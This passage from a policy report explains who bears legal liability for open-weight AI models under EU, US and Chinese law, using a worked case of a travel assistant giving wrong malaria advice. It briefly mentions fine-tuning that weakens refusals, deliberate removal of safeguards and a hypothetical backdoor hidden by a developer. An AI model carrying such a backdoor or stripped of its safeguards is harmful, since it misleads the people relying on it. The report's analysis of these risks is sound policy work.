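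The amount of computing a modification uses is a poor measure of how much it affects safety. In Guo and colleagues' study, training a Llama model on 100 harmless examples weakened its refusals and took a negligible fraction of the original computing. Deliberately removing a powerful model's safeguards would also take far less computing than the limit. Because that limit is only "indicative", the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly altered the systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

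An adopter can also become a provider without changing the model. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the European market and a company puts the model into a product there anyway, the Commission considers that company the model's provider. European adopters should therefore check whether the licence excludes the EU.

### The adopter's duties and their dates

Separate rules cover AI systems, the finished products built around models. The travel company from earlier sections would be the provider of its assistant because it built the assistant and offers it under its own name. It must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The company is also a deployer, which is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

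The heaviest duties concern high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit or marking exams. Under Article 26 of the Act, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow its instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must also tell workers and the people affected by the system's decisions that it is in use.

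For high-risk uses such as hiring, building a system from open weights brings much more legal work than buying a finished one. An employer that buys a hiring tool has only a deployer's duties under the EU AI Act. One that builds its own is also the provider, so it must manage the risks, write the technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before using it.

In July 2026 the EU postponed several of these duties through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744). The dates below for high-risk systems come from a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI was not postponed.

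| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties; telling people that they are talking to an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026; new bans concerning intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Provider duties for models released before August 2025 |
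| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

### Compensation for defective products

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it doesn't compensate people who suffer harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturer was careful. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. Claimants have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them.

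The Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. If a case is too technical for the injured person to prove, or the manufacturer refuses to hand over evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective. An adopter that has kept its test results and logs can defend itself much better. Manufacturers can't use a contract to avoid claims from injured people, so the words "without any warranty" in a licence don't protect a developer from such claims.

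Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally qualify. It is less clear whether a company qualifies if it gives away the weights to sell cloud services, as Amazon does with Ergo. Software whose licence has commercial restrictions may not count as open-source. A business that builds exempt software into its own product is responsible for any defect the software causes.

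A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it to use becomes its manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. No minimum amount of computing applies, so fine-tuning that uses 50,000 times less computing than the AI Act's limit could still make an adopter the manufacturer of the modified model.

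A developer that invites people to fine-tune its model has arguably foreseen that they will change it, but it can't have assessed the risk of every possible change. Courts will have to decide how specific that foresight must be. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors of open-weight models legally responsible for a proportionate share of foreseeable harm.

### American law and the bills in Congress

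The United States has no comparable federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to disclose safety risks, but Chae and colleagues note that it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example above was trained with about a sixteenth of that number.

Another California law, AB 316, matters more to adopters. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't specify how the developer, modifier and user should divide the cost. Whether American product-liability law covers AI software is also unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but that ruling was preliminary.

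Congress is considering three main proposals on advanced AI, but none has passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The last column shows their probable effects on open weights.

| Proposal | Distinctive measure | Likely effect on open weights |
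|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Depends on how the regulator uses its power to block models |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | The government decides while it can still prevent publication |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Developers might have to pay for harm caused by copies they no longer control |

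The MONITOR Act suits open-weight models best, because an order to block a model after release can't reach copies people have already downloaded. The SAFE AI Act would give developers a strong financial reason to test before release, but its effect depends on whether they remain liable after someone else fine-tunes the model. Some companies might stop publishing weights if they remain liable, but otherwise a trivial modification might end their liability.

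Existing federal policy has been lighter on open models. Cooley cites reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models exclude open-weight ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that the reviews should include them. Leaving them out is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a review before release matters more when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

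### Chinese rules

China regulates public AI services more directly than downloads. Klyman describes measures from 2023 that require companies offering generative AI services to act against illegal use, for example by warning or suspending users. Those duties suit a company that runs a model for customers, since a developer can't suspend someone who has downloaded the weights. In February 2024 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued guidance on 31 safety risks that developers must address, including content that subverts state power. Such rules may help explain the political slant that CAISI measured in Chinese models, and a foreign company that downloads the weights gets that slant with them.

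TC260 also publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance. Its September 2025 edition warned that flaws in an open base model can spread to the systems built on it. The Jamestown Foundation expects China to adopt a tiered approach, in which developers could release basic models freely, the government would review the security of more advanced ones, and the most sensitive would stay in China. The draft export controls published in October 2026 are consistent with that prediction. Under a tiered approach, as under the MONITOR Act, the main decision would come before a model is published, though Beijing also wants to keep valuable technology in China.

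### Whether a ban could work

American officials have considered going further than the procurement limits the House chairmen propose. SiliconANGLE cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on a trade blacklist, which would effectively have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said that the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models.

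Tech Policy Press disputes the common objection that nobody can ban a file already on thousands of computers. It argues that most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would be more effective against large models such as Kimi K3, which few people could run secretly because it needs dozens of graphics processors. It would have much less effect on a small model that can run on a laptop.

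A ban would also have to cover derivatives, or companies could evade it by using a renamed copy. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that public records would often be too poor to identify those copies, so enforcers would need to compare the models' weights directly. Constitutional challenges are also likely. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

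The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, opposes a categorical ban on Chinese open models because American startups and researchers rely on them. It would rather regulate conduct than code. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that restrictions alone push people towards compressed copies and foreign services that are harder to supervise. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a middle course of requiring any model, Chinese or American, to pass safety tests before companies can market it.

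A US ban on Chinese models would work best on businesses such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which keep records and answer to regulators. It could plausibly reduce American companies' dependence on those models or their exposure to hidden flaws. It would be a weak response to misuse because it would do far less to stop criminals, particularly those outside the United States. Safety tests for every model would address hidden flaws more directly and leave companies more choice.

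### Who answers when an assistant harms a customer

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the decisions it controlled. Developers control training and release, sites such as Hugging Face control what they reveal about a model's origin, companies that build products control permissions and human approval, and users control whether they deliberately misuse the model. He compares this to road safety, where separate rules apply to carmakers, drivers and bars that serve drunk customers.

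Suppose a developer publishes a 70-billion-parameter model for free. A volunteer fine-tunes it for customer service and posts the new version. A travel company fine-tunes that version on its old transcripts and pays a host to run it. A customer in France asks the company's assistant whether a trip requires malaria tablets. The assistant says no, and the customer catches malaria and spends two weeks in hospital.

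| Party | What it controlled | What it would probably answer for | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Original training, testing, documentation, release | Its AI Act duties; a defect in the original model, if the release was commercial | Whether free weights that promote a paid service are commercial |
| Modifier (the volunteer) | First fine-tuning and its description | Carelessness, such as hiding a known fault | Whether it owed the customer any duty of care |
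| Host | Compression, settings, server software | Promises in its contract; faults it introduced | Whether changing the precision is a substantial modification |
| Adopter (the travel company) | Second fine-tuning, instructions, filters, testing, the decision to answer health questions | The customer's injury; failing to say that the assistant was an AI | Whether a wrong answer is a product defect |

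The customer would almost certainly sue the travel company first. It offered the assistant under its own name, and it could have blocked medical questions or sent them to a person. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a customer after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind French courts, but the same argument would probably fail there too.

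The product-liability claim is uncertain. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The new Directive covers software but not mere information. The travel company could argue that it only gave bad information, and the customer could reply that the software produced the advice and was unsafe. If the company won that argument, the customer would have to rely on ordinary national law, such as negligence or contract.

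The developer could argue that its model card warned against medical use, that later fine-tuning caused the fault, or that the release falls under the open-source exception. The developer's case would be weaker if the original model already gave the same wrong answer. The travel company can check this by running the question on the original weights, the volunteer's version and its own. It should also test the host's copy, because aggressive compression could have introduced the error. These tests require a saved copy of each version.

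Suppose the wrong advice had instead come from a backdoor that the developer hid in the model. Buytaert's principle would make the developer responsible, because it alone controlled that choice. But under the Directive, the travel company could still have to compensate the customer, as the manufacturer of the assistant. Some countries let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Because backdoor scanners sometimes work, even a company that couldn't afford to use them would find that defence harder to make.

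The law departs from the principle here because a customer in hospital can't be expected to investigate four parties and several sets of weights. It is fairer to let the customer claim from the company that offered the assistant and let that company recover the money from whoever caused the fault. With open weights, recovery often fails because the licence disclaims any warranty, the developer may be on another continent, and the volunteer may be anonymous or have no money. An adopter can therefore end up paying for decisions it didn't control.

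The principle works better for deciding who must prevent harm. The developer can test the model before release, the host can disclose how it compresses the weights, and the travel company can keep the assistant from giving medical advice. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition is harder to meet while other developers remain about half a year behind the frontier.

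An adopter that doesn't want to bear the whole cost has to pay someone to share it, through a contract with a host, a commercial licence with an indemnity, or insurance. Before signing, the travel company should ask whether the cover still applies after it fine-tunes the model, since fine-tuning is the change most likely to make the company legally responsible.
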